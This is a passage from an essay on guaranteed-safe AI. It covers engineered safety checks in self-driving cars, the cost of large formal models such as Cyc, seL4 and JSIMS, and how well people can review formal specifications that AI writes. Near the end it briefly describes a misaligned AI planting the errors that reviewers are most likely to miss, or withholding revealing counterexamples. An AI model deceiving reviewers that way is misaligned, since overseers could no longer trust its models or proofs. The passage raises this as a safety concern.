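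Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, told Axios that "pure end-to-end systems" did not meet the company's safety bar at the scale it operates. This could be the most relevant evidence in the dispute, since Waymo has tried both designs. But he gave no data, and Axios points out that the standards Waymo recommends would favour Waymo, which has a head start, over newer rivals.

Driving only in certain areas probably explains only part of the result, because both comparisons use human drivers from the same cities and leave out motorways. Analysts still consider it a limitation that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The record is therefore little evidence of how the cars would perform on a snowy country road.

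Other critics credit automatic emergency braking, a much older technology. According to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), they argue that comparing cars full of expensive sensors with an average fleet, including old cars and distracted drivers, mainly demonstrates the effect of that braking. The crash types only partly support this. In Teoh and colleagues' data, Waymo's cars ran into the back of another car twice, compared with about 22 times for human drivers over the same distance. Emergency braking could explain much of that difference. But nearly half of the injury crashes that Waymo says it avoided were collisions with other vehicles at intersections, where it had 15 and estimated that human drivers would have had 404. Obeying signals and never being drunk or distracted seem more likely explanations there, and either a learned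 or a hand-written driver could do both.

The two rear-end crashes are the kind that the first rule of RSS, not to hit the car in front, is meant to prevent. Waymo has almost eliminated such crashes without publishing a proof that they cannot happen. A system can evidently handle the most common dangers well without a formal guarantee, though a guarantee could still improve on two crashes in 50 million miles.

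It is equally hard to credit the low crash rate to the recent growth of learning. Teoh and colleagues cite earlier studies that found crash rates 64% below human drivers' for Google's programme in 2017 and 55% below for Waymo in 2024. Their own study found a similar reduction of 68%, although Waymo had moved from many specialised modules towards a few large models. This does not prove that the modules were just as safe, because the early cars had test drivers who could intervene and the studies used different methods. Learning may have helped mainly by letting Waymo expand to more cities without its crash rate getting worse.

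### What regulators ask for

American regulators rely mainly on crash reports. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving, and in June 2025 it raised the threshold so that companies report fewer minor contacts. It does not require them to report mileage, which is needed to calculate a crash rate. Teoh and colleagues could study only Waymo because no other company had published enough data. They recommend mandatory mileage reports by month and location, and limits on what companies may redact.

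European rules demand more before a car goes on sale. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, even contains a small hand-written model. If another car cuts in, the automated car must avoid a collision whenever the time left before impact is more than

v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 seconds,

where v is how much faster the automated car is travelling. The formula allows 0.35 seconds to react and then assumes braking at 6 m/s². At a difference of 10 metres a second, the car must cope if it has more than about 1.2 seconds, or 12 metres. Like RSS, this turns an assumption about braking into a line between avoidable and unavoidable crashes. However, the regulation uses the line to judge tests. It does not require the car to run the formula, or the maker to prove anything about its software.

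The broader UN regulation on automated driving systems requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk. Authorities also examine how the manufacturer manages safety, run tests and monitor the vehicles in use. A manufacturer could include a proof in its safety case, but test results, simulations and records of careful development can also support the argument. Waymo already uses a safety case to decide whether a new version is ready, and later checks that decision against its crash statistics. Waymo (2025) has also published its release criteria.

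Tesla's application for European exemptions for its supervised system relies mostly on statistical evidence. The company's *Article 39* dashboard reports no safety-critical events in more than 230,000 scenario tests in six European cities, where each test is an encounter with something like a roundabout or crosswalk. If the tests were independent and typical of later use, Tesla could be 95% confident that there would be fewer than about 1.3 such events per 100,000 encounters. But the tests took place on fixed routes, so they were probably neither independent nor typical.

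Regulators therefore ask for process and statistical evidence, as aviation authorities did with ACAS X. A developer could meet these requirements without formal models, so the law does not explain why such models remain in use.

### A remnant or a stable design

On one reading of this history, engineered checks are a remnant that will last only until customers and regulators trust the networks. Tesla has removed most of its explicit code and carries passengers without a driver. Waymo's validation layer already contains learned parts, and the structured outputs it relies on could disappear, as the old modules did. NVIDIA's classical stack must limit the car to situations that the stack can handle whenever it takes over, and this limit will become more annoying as the learned driver improves.

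On the other reading, designs will settle on a learned driver with a small engineered check. The driver has to cope with hand signals, burning vehicles and everything else on a street, while the check needs only braking limits, speed limits and the positions of nearby objects. Those limits do not change when the driver improves. Waymo has enough data and computing power to drop the check if it only made up for weaknesses in the learned driver, yet the company calls the layer "non-negotiable". Critics predicted that companies would abandon such layers once learned systems worked well, so the most experienced operator's choice to keep one is evidence against that prediction.

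The second reading currently fits the evidence better, but it is only a modest success for guaranteed safe AI. The idea of limiting an opaque driver from outside has lasted better than the idea of proving that the limits are enough. Waymo still uses an engineered check, which may be partly learned, but it has not published a world model or proof to support it.

Tesla's service could change this judgement if it matched Waymo's record on similar roads and turned out to have no separate check, but it is far too early to tell. At the human rate in Waymo's cities, we would expect fewer than one crash with a serious injury in Tesla's 3.1 million miles. Even to show with 95% confidence that its rate is below the human one, Tesla would need about 14 million miles without such a crash. In December 2026 Tesla claimed 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million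 Autonomous Miles* reported that it was unclear whether that total included supervised driving.

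## What large engineered models cost to build and maintain

A formal model of a power grid or a biology laboratory would be far larger than the engineered check in a self-driving car, which can be small. The bitter lesson objection depends on the assumption that people cannot write such large models fast enough, and several big projects show roughly how much labour this takes.

After people write a model, they have to check it, by proving things about it or comparing it with reality, and then keep it accurate as the world changes. Making a model cheaper to write does not automatically make it cheaper to check or maintain.

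### Cyc

The American AI researcher Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984 to give computers common sense. His earlier programs had made promising discoveries and then stopped producing new ones, which he blamed on their lack of general knowledge. His staff wrote down, in a logical language, facts too obvious to appear in an encyclopedia, such as that people have to be awake to eat, or that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter but half a table is not a table (Lenat 1995). Once Cyc had enough of these facts, Lenat expected it to learn the rest by reading.

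Yuxi Liu's essay *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) puts Cyc's totals at about 30 million assertions, $200 million and 2,000 person-years, which works out to about $7 an assertion. If people wrote all the assertions by hand, each person averaged roughly one every eight minutes of the working day.

In 1986, Lenat estimated that Cyc would need at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years, and probably twice that. He was about right on the labour, but the team wrote at least 50 times as many rules as he expected, and Cyc still could not learn the rest by itself. Its makers considered it ready for commercial work after 31 years, according to MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016). The CIA, Goldman Sachs and the Cleveland Clinic were among those that tried it for jobs such as detecting insider trading, according to Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI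 the Facts of Life*. Liu concludes that the project failed. Marcus is more sympathetic in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*. He doesn't expect anyone to use Cyc in place of a large language model, but thinks that getting machines to reason about common sense is still an unsolved problem.

Writing the model was clearly the largest cost. Upkeep should have been fairly cheap, because common-sense facts, such as that apples fall when dropped, rarely change. The team's bigger difficulty was that common sense has no obvious limit, so they could not tell how much was missing. A model for a safety proof is easier to finish, because its makers can stop adding to it once it is sound and the proof succeeds.

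### The seL4 microkernel

A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps programs apart. seL4 is a very small kernel, and in 2009 its developers finished a proof that its code does what its specification requires. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein et al., 2014) describes the labour involved in unusual detail.

The team designed and wrote the seL4 kernel in 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20 more, of which 9 went into tools that other projects could reuse and 11 into work specific to seL4. Writing the formal descriptions of the kernel took only seven person-months of this. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, puts the original proof at 200,000 lines for 8,500 lines of code, or about 24 lines of proof per line of code.

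Klein and colleagues calculate that their kernel cost $362 per line of code, and estimate that a similar new one would cost $127 a line because the tools and methods already exist. The industry's rule of thumb for conventional high-assurance software is about $1,000 a line, without a proof that the code is correct. Proof therefore saved money for a kernel that needed very high assurance anyway, but it would not for ordinary software. The proof also exposed 144 defects in the C code, beyond the 16 already found through student projects and a port to another type of processor.

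After that, every change to the kernel could break part of the proof:

| Change | Work to make it | Work to repair the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisation | About a day | 2 to 3 days |
| New command that combines existing ones | 1 day | Up to a week |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Several person-months | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
| Single-use permission to reply to a message | Under 5% of the code | About 1 person-year |

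Adding the reply permission took a lot of work because the proof relied throughout on strict conditions for creating and deleting permissions, and the kernel now had to do both in the middle of other operations. Some of the statements the proof needed turned out to be false. But verified code no longer needs fixes for programming errors, which make up much of the maintenance of other software.

By 2026, according to Heiser, the proofs had grown to well over a million lines, partly because the team had proved more properties on more types of processor. The team had also calculated the longest time that any operation in the kernel could take, using figures from Arm, the processor designer, for how long each instruction takes. That result went out of date when Arm stopped publishing the figures and the team could not extend the analysis to newer Arm chips. They have since redone it for open-source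 processors.

The defence agency DARPA used the seL4 kernel in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS). Engineers rebuilt the software of drones and other vehicles to stop attackers from taking control of them. They left some of the software unverified and used seL4 to isolate it from the parts that fly the aircraft. In 2021 DARPA invited hackers at the DEF CON conference to steal a drone protected this way, and Heiser reports that nobody succeeded. The Chinese carmaker NIO has used seL4 in its cars since 2024. But Heiser says most of the successful products came from companies that worked closely with seL4's creators or hired several graduates of their university.

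Proof was by far the largest cost of seL4, and most of it had little to do with the outside world. The specification defines what the kernel should do, so nobody had to discover it by experiment. The proof does assume that the processor works as its manual describes, and Heiser says that if the hardware is faulty, "all bets are off". So seL4 is good evidence of what a large proof costs, but not of the cost of finding a true model of a grid or a laboratory.

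### The Joint Simulation System

By the mid-1990s the American army, navy, air force and marines were each developing their own computer simulations of war. The Pentagon wanted to train commanders from all four together, so it set out to connect the simulations in a Joint Simulation System (JSIMS). *Military Training*, a 1995 report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, gave 1999 as the date for first use and 2003 for the full system. The developers expected to write more than a million lines of code for the integration alone, according to Route Fifty's *DOD integrates best sim tools* (1997).

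The Pentagon cancelled JSIMS in December 2002, when it was almost two years late. Tiron reports in *Pentagon cancels program with 'checkered' past* that the developers were then delivering the first version. Nextgov's *Military delays war training* (2003) puts the cost at $800 million over seven years, while the defence journalist Sandra Erwin puts it at $1 billion over a decade.

*Joint Simulation System (JSIMS)*, by the Pentagon's test office, describes the first version of the simulation. Users had trouble installing it and starting the component models together. It was unstable and could not keep up with real time even in small scenarios. These faults were so serious that the military stopped testing whether it was realistic enough for training. After four rounds of fixes, commanders still could not train with it.

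Bad management contributed. The money came through nine separate funding streams, and the general in charge said there should have been one. But the army's land simulation was in better shape than the program as a whole. The army had spent $300 million on it over ten years, and the army's director of simulation told National Defense that 70 to 75% of the land models were complete. The Pentagon let the army carry on with that part alone. According to War on the Rocks, several attempts to integrate military simulations in the 1990s all missed their goals.

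| Project | Size | Effort | Upkeep | Result | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc | About 30 million assertions | 2,000 person-years, $200 million | Probably low for each assertion | Some commercial use, but it never learned by itself | Writing |
| seL4 | 8,500 lines of code, 200,000 of proof at first | 2.2 person-years to write, about 20 to prove | From days to 2 person-years for each change | In use in drones and cars | Proof |
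| JSIMS | Over a million lines planned for integration | 7 to 10 years, $0.8 to $1 billion | Cancelled before regular use | Never fit for training | Joining the parts and checking the result |

### Why models do not simply add up

Paul Davis studied this problem for the National Research Council, which advises the US government. Davis (2006), in *Composability*, separates five things that must go right when one model passes data to another:

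- Syntax: the second model can read the data.
- Semantics: both models use the data to mean the same thing, such as the current strength of a battalion.
- Pragmatics: the meaning also fits the context. A "force ratio" may compare two whole armies or a few vehicles in one skirmish.
- Assumptions: the first model calculates the quantity in a way that suits the second. "Temperature" might be that of the sea surface, or an average along the path of a sonar signal.
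- Validity: the assumptions are true. Two models can agree perfectly and both be wrong.

A computer can check the first automatically. The others require people who understand both models, and Davis notes that many military models are old and badly documented. The number of possible connections also grows faster than the number of models. JSIMS had at least seven component models, and seven models can form 21 pairs.

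Combining models from different fields creates a further problem, because the joint system may behave in ways that neither field has studied. Suppose an economist takes the number of sick workers from an epidemic model in which people always mix at the same rate. When workers start to run out of money, some go back to work while still infectious, and the disease spreads faster. Neither model includes this effect, so somebody has to investigate it, add it and check it, even if each model worked well on its own.

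Climate scientists built models of the atmosphere and ocean separately and tested each with observed conditions at the boundary between them. When they joined the two, small errors in the exchange of heat and water built up until the simulated climate drifted away from the real one. For years, many groups added artificial corrections, called flux adjustments, to prevent this drift. Better models later made most of these corrections unnecessary. Climate models are also harder to check than weather models, because forecasters can compare a weather forecast with the outcome within days but must wait decades to do the same for a climate projection for 2080.

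Large energy models take a lot of work to keep accurate. The US Energy Information Administration uses its National Energy Modeling System to project American energy use decades ahead. Separate modules cover sectors such as electricity, transport and housing, and the system runs them repeatedly until their prices and quantities agree. New laws and technologies keep making parts of the model obsolete. The agency published no long-term outlook in 2024 so its staff could update the system to handle hydrogen, carbon capture and other new technologies.

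Heiser states that the effort of verification grows with the square of the size of the specification. If so, a system with a specification ten times as large as seL4's would take 100 times the effort, or 1,100 person-years instead of 11. If engineers could divide it into ten equal parts and prove each separately, the total would fall to 110 person-years. Heiser calls this saving highly optimistic, because the parts also need specifications for how they interact. The potential saving is still the best argument for the assume-guarantee reasoning that Dalrymple favours. Dividing a model this way works for a tank and a pumping station with one pipe between them, but it is harder for an epidemic and an economy, which affect each other in many more ways.

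### The comparison with the Large Hadron Collider

An early version of Dalrymple's plan called for a single formal model of much of the world. In *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (Davidad is Dalrymple's online name), Kolly and Segerie explain that very capable language models would build it from existing human knowledge and people would check it line by line. They compare the result to a mixture of Google Earth and two video games. Dalrymple agreed that this would be one of humanity's most significant scientific projects, but believed it would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider.

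Kolly and Segerie give no budget to support this, and they list several reasons for doubt. Much of the knowledge is not in a form that a computer can use. Nobody had run a simulation in the mathematical framework that Dalrymple wanted for handling uncertainty, and one of its inventors thought only three people in the world fully understood it. They were also unsure how much of nature and civilisation the model would have to include.

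They thought the model could leave out physics below the level of quantum chemistry. A reader who had worked on quantum chemistry simulations replied that even modelling at that level was far beyond what was feasible, since calculating the quantum motion of atomic nuclei in a cube one nanometre wide could take several days on hundreds of processor cores. A cautious model would not need such a calculation for every object, but it would need some justified limit on what the chemistry could do. The reader who had raised the zero-day example asked whether the budget included formally verified computers.

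The figures for seL4 give a rough idea of that last item. The collider cost roughly $5 billion to build. At $362 a line, that would pay for verifying about 14 million lines of code, and an ordinary operating system has tens of millions. At $127 a line, it would pay for about 39 million, which might be enough for one operating system if the cost grew only in proportion to size. If the cost grew quadratically, as Heiser has it, $5 billion would be far too little.

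The collider comparison therefore looks much too optimistic for a model of the whole world if people are paid to write it. It is little help in estimating the cost of the narrower models that Ammann now proposes. The comparison was also based from the start on AI systems doing most of the writing, so its accuracy depends on how much they reduce the cost.

### What AI labour has made cheaper

Two results from 2026 show very large savings. The first comes from *MirrorCode*, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The AI must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code or using the internet, and its version must produce exactly the same output as the original, including on tests the AI never sees.

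Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics program of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251, a job that Epoch AI estimates would take an engineer without AI 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. The result is less impressive if the model had memorised the original, which is public and may have been in its training data. Epoch AI found that models also rebuilt programs they showed no sign of having memorised, but it could not rule out that memorisation helped. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Opus 4.7 had the highest success rate, 56%, and one attempt at a large program took 19 days and cost $2,600. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that every model failed on the most complex programs.

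The second result involves a product in use, Bun, which runs and builds JavaScript software. It consisted of 535,496 lines of code in the programming language Zig. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how he had an early version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 translate it into Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many kinds of memory error. He expected the work to take a small team of engineers a full year. The AI took 11 days, with up to 64 copies working at once. Willison (2026) gives the cost as about $165,000 at the prices Anthropic charges customers, or about 31 cents per line of the original. The new version has been running inside Anthropic's own coding tool since June, and hardly anyone noticed the change.

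Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so he had an interest in a good result. The $165,000 also leaves out his time. He spent about three hours working out translation rules with the AI before it wrote any code, then monitored it for most of the 11 days and corrected the process when something went wrong. At one point, copies of the AI were undoing each other's work.

His account also shows how much checking the project needed. The compiler rejected some errors, and Bun already had a test suite with a million checks, written in a language that did not depend on Zig. Two more copies of the AI reviewed every change solely for mistakes. A reviewer caught one error that the compiler had accepted, in which the new code released a piece of memory while another part of the program was still using it.

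Neither project produced a proof, though proofs should suit AI labour even better than tests do. seL4's developers already run all their proofs automatically after each change, which shows them which parts have broken. An AI system could work through those failures with little supervision, and might turn a person-year of repairs into days. This is still a forecast, and Tan's weak results on a real cryptography library are a reason for caution. To save money, AI labour would have to cost less than the $127 a line that Klein and colleagues estimated for people repeating their work, and a fair comparison would have to include the cost of writing and checking the specification.

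### Work without an answer to compare

Both projects had an existing standard for correct behavior. Epoch AI's testers could run the original program on any input to see what the copy should have produced. Bun's tests recorded years of decisions about how the program should behave. A proof checker can likewise accept or reject any proof once people have settled the specification.

People who model a society have no original program to run, only records of the past. Those records can omit a rule that matters, as in Aguilar Martín's board game, or be a poor guide to the effects of a new policy, as Lucas warned. AI systems may help by reading reports, finding inconsistencies or suggesting experiments, but people still have to take physical measurements, such as those of a pump, and wait for the results of experiments that may take a year.

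An AI system could probably translate the National Energy Modeling System into another programming language within weeks, because the new version's output could be checked against the old version's. The AI could write the code to add a hydrogen market in an afternoon, but there would be very little to test it against because that market hardly exists yet.

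## Whether people can check models that machines write

If an AI system writes a formal model and its safety specification, a small program can check the proof, but somebody still has to confirm that the model and the specification match what people intended. People then have to trust whoever confirms this, instead of whoever found the proof.

### Why a proof checker cannot confirm the meaning

Suppose a factory asks an AI system for a specification that keeps its storage tank from overflowing. The right answer is h ≤ 2.0 at all times, where h is the water level in metres. The AI system writes this instead:

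*Whenever the alarm sounds, the drain opens within 5 seconds.*

This specification is well formed and sounds like a safety rule. It is easy to prove because the formal model already includes the rule that the drain opens at most 5 seconds after the alarm, but it puts no limit on the water level. If a stronger pump delivers 0.06 cubic metres a second, the water can pass 2.0 metres before the drain opens and keep rising afterwards, and the specification still holds. The checker correctly accepts the proof because it uses only the model, the specification and the proof, none of which contains the factory's request.

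Mistakes in the model can be just as harmful. If the AI system writes that the inflow is always at least 0.05 and, a few pages later, that it is never more than 0.04, no behaviour fits the model. That means no unsafe behaviour fits it, so anyone can prove any specification. Software can find such contradictions, and Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, include a test for them among the checks they want for every AI-written specification. The test would not catch the missing water level, because the drain rule doesn't contradict anything else in the model.

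*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) argues that only the user can settle whether a specification is right, because the intention exists only in the user's head. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) uses 182 small programs that pass verification in Dafny even though their formal contracts do not match their English descriptions. The original collection's makers chose the programs for this reason, so the sample cannot show how common such mismatches are, but it does show that a successful proof cannot rule them out.

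### How often AI systems get the meaning wrong

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) surveys 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour in language-model agents. It concludes that translations into formal language are usually well formed but often wrong in meaning. On one benchmark, 24.8 to 34.2% of translations into PDDL had the right meaning. PDDL is a language for stating what each action requires and what it changes, so a PDDL file is a small formal world model. The survey gives seven of its nine main findings the lowest grade of certainty, because each rests on one or two studies in narrow domains.

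Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, tested a harder situation, in which the program may be wrong. They gave language models an English description of a task and a human-written C program for it, and asked for a formal specification. Of these programs, 903 were faulty, so a faithful specification should have made verification fail.

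| Specifications for 903 faulty programs | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well formed | 490 | 727 | 513 |
| Well formed and faithful | 222 | 235 | 219 |
| Passed the faulty program because it copied the fault | 48 | 27 | 36 |
| Passed the faulty program because it was too weak | 35 | 6 | 33 |

GPT-5.5 wrote far more well-formed specifications than the other two models, but hardly any more that were faithful. The researchers could not classify 303 of its specifications, some of which may have been right. They had also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning.

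A specification can copy a program's fault. For example, a program that should return the largest number in a list might return the first instead. A weak specification would require only that the result come from the list. A misled specification would require the first number, so the faulty program would pass with a valid proof. Misled specifications were more common than weak ones for all three models.

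For correct programs, the models wrote more provable specifications when they saw only the code than when they also saw the description. In one case, the specification repeated the program's formula, and the verifier proved it at once. When the model also saw the description, it wrote a definition closer to the original task, and the verifier could not complete the proof. Developers who keep whichever specification passes verification will therefore tend to keep specifications that repeat the code.

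Results are better on short, standard programming problems. In *AuXSpec*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) asked models to write specifications in Lean. Claude Opus 5 met all the automatic criteria on its first attempt for 57.7% of problems, and at least once in four attempts for 81.3%. Some of the failures were code that did not compile, which is harmless because it is easy to notice. Errors that pass the automatic checks are more worrying. Experts read 100 specifications that had passed, written by models the researchers had trained for the task, and found errors in 10, all concerning which inputs count as valid.

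Benchmarks contain such errors too. Amster and colleagues report that when the vericoding benchmark's developers, who include Tegmark, checked its specifications by hand, they found about a tenth too weak and another sixth poorly translated from the original task.

### How well reviewers catch errors

*STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023), the most direct study of human review, asked 62 people to check specifications for robots playing capture the flag. The specifications used signal temporal logic, in which a rule might require a robot to stay a metre from its opponents throughout the first ten seconds. Each participant judged 30 specifications, deciding for each whether every plan that satisfied it would win the game.

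On average, participants were right 45% of the time. Half the specifications were valid, so approving all of them unread would have scored about 50%. Participants leaned towards approval, and when a specification allowed the team to lose, they missed the problem more often than they found it. Translating the formulas into English or drawing them as decision trees made no detectable difference.

Only 13 of the 62 participants said they were familiar with formal methods. Those who were familiar tended to score somewhat better but were especially prone to overconfidence. The test was a game for volunteers, most of whom were not engineers, and its specifications had only 17 to 49 symbols. Professional reviewers with more time and training would probably do better, but the result gives little reason to assume that formal models are easy to audit. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers that claimed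 formal specifications were interpretable, and none had tested the claim on people.

Earlier experiments on whether people can read and write formal specifications had mixed results. Even computer scientists trained in a formal language fell back on everyday reasoning when a specification referred to real things, as every statement in a world model does. People who knew temporal logic translated formulas into English fairly well but made many more mistakes translating English into formulas, which favours having machines write the formulas and people read them. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) reports preliminary results showing that people also make errors in specifications they write themselves, even with a working knowledge of the logic.

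Experts can catch many errors when the specifications are short. Wang, Yuan and colleagues reviewed 300 problems whose specifications and programs had already passed tests and AI judges. They found errors in 21 problems by reading them. Attempts to prove the programs correct revealed one more that the reviewers had missed, and the number of errors missed by both methods is unknown.

Lahiri gives an example of a flaw that reviewers missed. GPT-4 wrote a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. The specification required every element of the result to appear in both lists, without repetitions. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but automated testing found that an empty result always satisfies it.

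### Remedies and how far researchers have tested them

One remedy is to show reviewers examples instead of formulas. For the tank, an AI system could describe a day on which the alarm sounded, the drain opened 4 seconds later and the water reached 2.3 metres, and ask whether the specification should allow it. An operator can answer that question without ever having read a formula.

Lahiri reports a small trial of this idea with TiCoder, a tool that finds inputs for which several AI-written programs give different outputs and asks the user which output is right. Among 15 professional developers, the share of correct judgements about AI-written code rose from 40% to 84%. The trial used short programming exercises, so the result may not carry over to models of physical systems. Ammann proposes a similar method for world models, in which AI systems choose the counterexamples most likely to surprise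 an expert. The method depends on the AI system finding the revealing case and not withholding it.

Amster and colleagues tested another remedy, translating the formal specification back into English. One language model describes the specification without seeing the original request, and a second compares that description with the request. For the tank, the first model would write that the drain opens soon after the alarm, and the second should detect that the factory had asked about overflowing. If the first model had seen the request, it might have described the missing limit as if it were in the formula.

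They scored the method by averaging the share of faithful specifications it accepted and the share of faulty ones it rejected. It scored 88 to 93% across four formal languages, compared with 80 to 84% for a single model that saw both texts. However, most of the gain came from wrongly disputing fewer faithful specifications. Accepting faulty specifications is the more serious mistake for safety, and in Lean the method accepted about 12% of them, compared with only 4% for a single model with the same background information.

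A stronger judge, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 91 to 95% in a single step and gained little from the translation. General progress in language models may therefore help more here than a special procedure, much as Sutton would expect. But all the specifications were short, and many of the planted errors were crude, such as a statement turned into its opposite.

AI judges do less well in other settings. *Fidelity Probes for Specification–Code Alignment* (2026) reports that an expert agreed with 93 of an automated judge's 120 verdicts on an initial specification. The expert also found that 5 of 30 edits meant to improve the specification introduced incorrect claims.

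Developers can also compare models written separately. If one AI system limits the tank's inflow to 0.04 and another to 0.06, the engineers know to measure the inflow. *Re:Form* (Yan, Che and colleagues, 2025) proposes formalising a user's request and the finished program independently, then proving the two specifications equivalent. Its experiments cover only the step of writing specifications from code.

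If two versions of a specification have the same source, their agreement is weak evidence that they are correct. Wang, Yuan and colleagues paired each specification with a version that a computer can run, usually adapted from the original, and proved that the two agreed. In 9 of the 300 problems they reviewed, both versions contained the same misunderstanding. Two AI systems that learned from the same faulty pump manual could likewise agree and both be wrong.

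The runnable versions were instead used to test specifications against data. A good specification should accept correct results and reject wrong ones. For the tank, engineers could raise the water level in a normal day's record to 2.3 metres and see whether the specification rejects it. The drain rule would accept the altered record, which would expose the omission. The test works only if somebody already knows that 2.3 metres is unsafe and thinks to try it.

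Feedback from a verifier is less reliable. Wang, Chen and colleagues had models reason about the task before writing a specification, then revise it over several rounds using the verifier's messages and an AI judge. For faulty programs, this raised the share of faithful specifications only from 25.0% to 29.5%. GPT-5.5 did best after one round of revision and then got worse. A model reasoning about a program in ordinary English also predicted whether the program met its requirements better than the formal specifications did.

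ARIA's work on review tools is at an earlier stage. Ammann wants the programme's modelling language to come with version control and shared editing, so that many people can correct one model. There are no tools to try yet, so nobody can measure whether they help reviewers catch more errors.

### Auditing by thousands of scientists

Ammann argued for keeping human experts in charge of modelling because a misaligned AI system could plant errors. The error rates above come from honest mistakes and from errors researchers planted, mostly by fixed rules. An AI system trying to get a proof accepted could choose the errors reviewers are most likely to miss, and the bias towards approval would help it.

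Dalrymple wants thousands or hundreds of thousands of scientists to act as auditors, and that many people could at least read a very large model. If the model had 30 million statements, as many as Cyc, and each took eight minutes to check, 100,000 scientists would need about one working week each, and 5,000 would need about five months each.

It is less certain that reviewers would find the errors. If each reviewer misses half of them, independently of the others, ten reviewers per statement would together miss about one error in a thousand. But if one error in ten goes unnoticed because of a misunderstanding that everyone in the field shares, at least 10% of errors will be missed however many reviewers check each statement. In a model of 30 million statements, even one wrong statement per million would mean 30 errors.

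Many of those mistakes would do no damage. A statement that overestimates the pump's strength makes the model more cautious, and a mistake about epidemics has no effect on a proof about a tank. A proof checker can list the assumptions that a particular proof uses, so reviewers can concentrate on those.

### Whether a huge formal model is opaque too

A sceptic can argue that a model too large for anyone to read is as opaque as a neural network, even if every line has an exact meaning. A formal language would then have little practical advantage, because people would have to trust the AI system that wrote the model, or another that summarised it.

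The best reply is that people can still check such a model in parts. An engineer can test the claim that "the open drain removes at least 0.05 cubic metres a second" with a bucket and a watch, without reading anything else. A single weight in a neural network doesn't correspond to a testable claim like this. Zheng and colleagues propose dividing systems into parts with explicit contracts between them, as in the assume-guarantee reasoning that Dalrymple favours. Their paper is an agenda and does not measure how much easier this makes a reviewer's job.

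Checking a model part by part works least well for finding what the model leaves out. Suppose the tank has a second inlet, for a fire-fighting system that nobody has used for years. The engineer at the pumping station confirms that inflow never exceeds 0.04, taking "inflow" to mean the flow through the main pipe. The engineer at the tank confirms that the level rises with inflow, taking it to mean all the water that enters. Each is right about one part, and the contracts appear to match, but the tank can still overflow because the 0.04 limit doesn't cover the second inlet.

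Zheng and colleagues want contracts to define their terms, units and limits. Defining "inflow" might lead someone to ask whether it includes every pipe. If nobody asks, a runtime monitor could still detect the level rising faster than the model allows. The engineers would then have only a few statements to check, and could find the second pipe by looking at the tank. If a neural network had made the wrong forecast, they would have no comparable list of statements.
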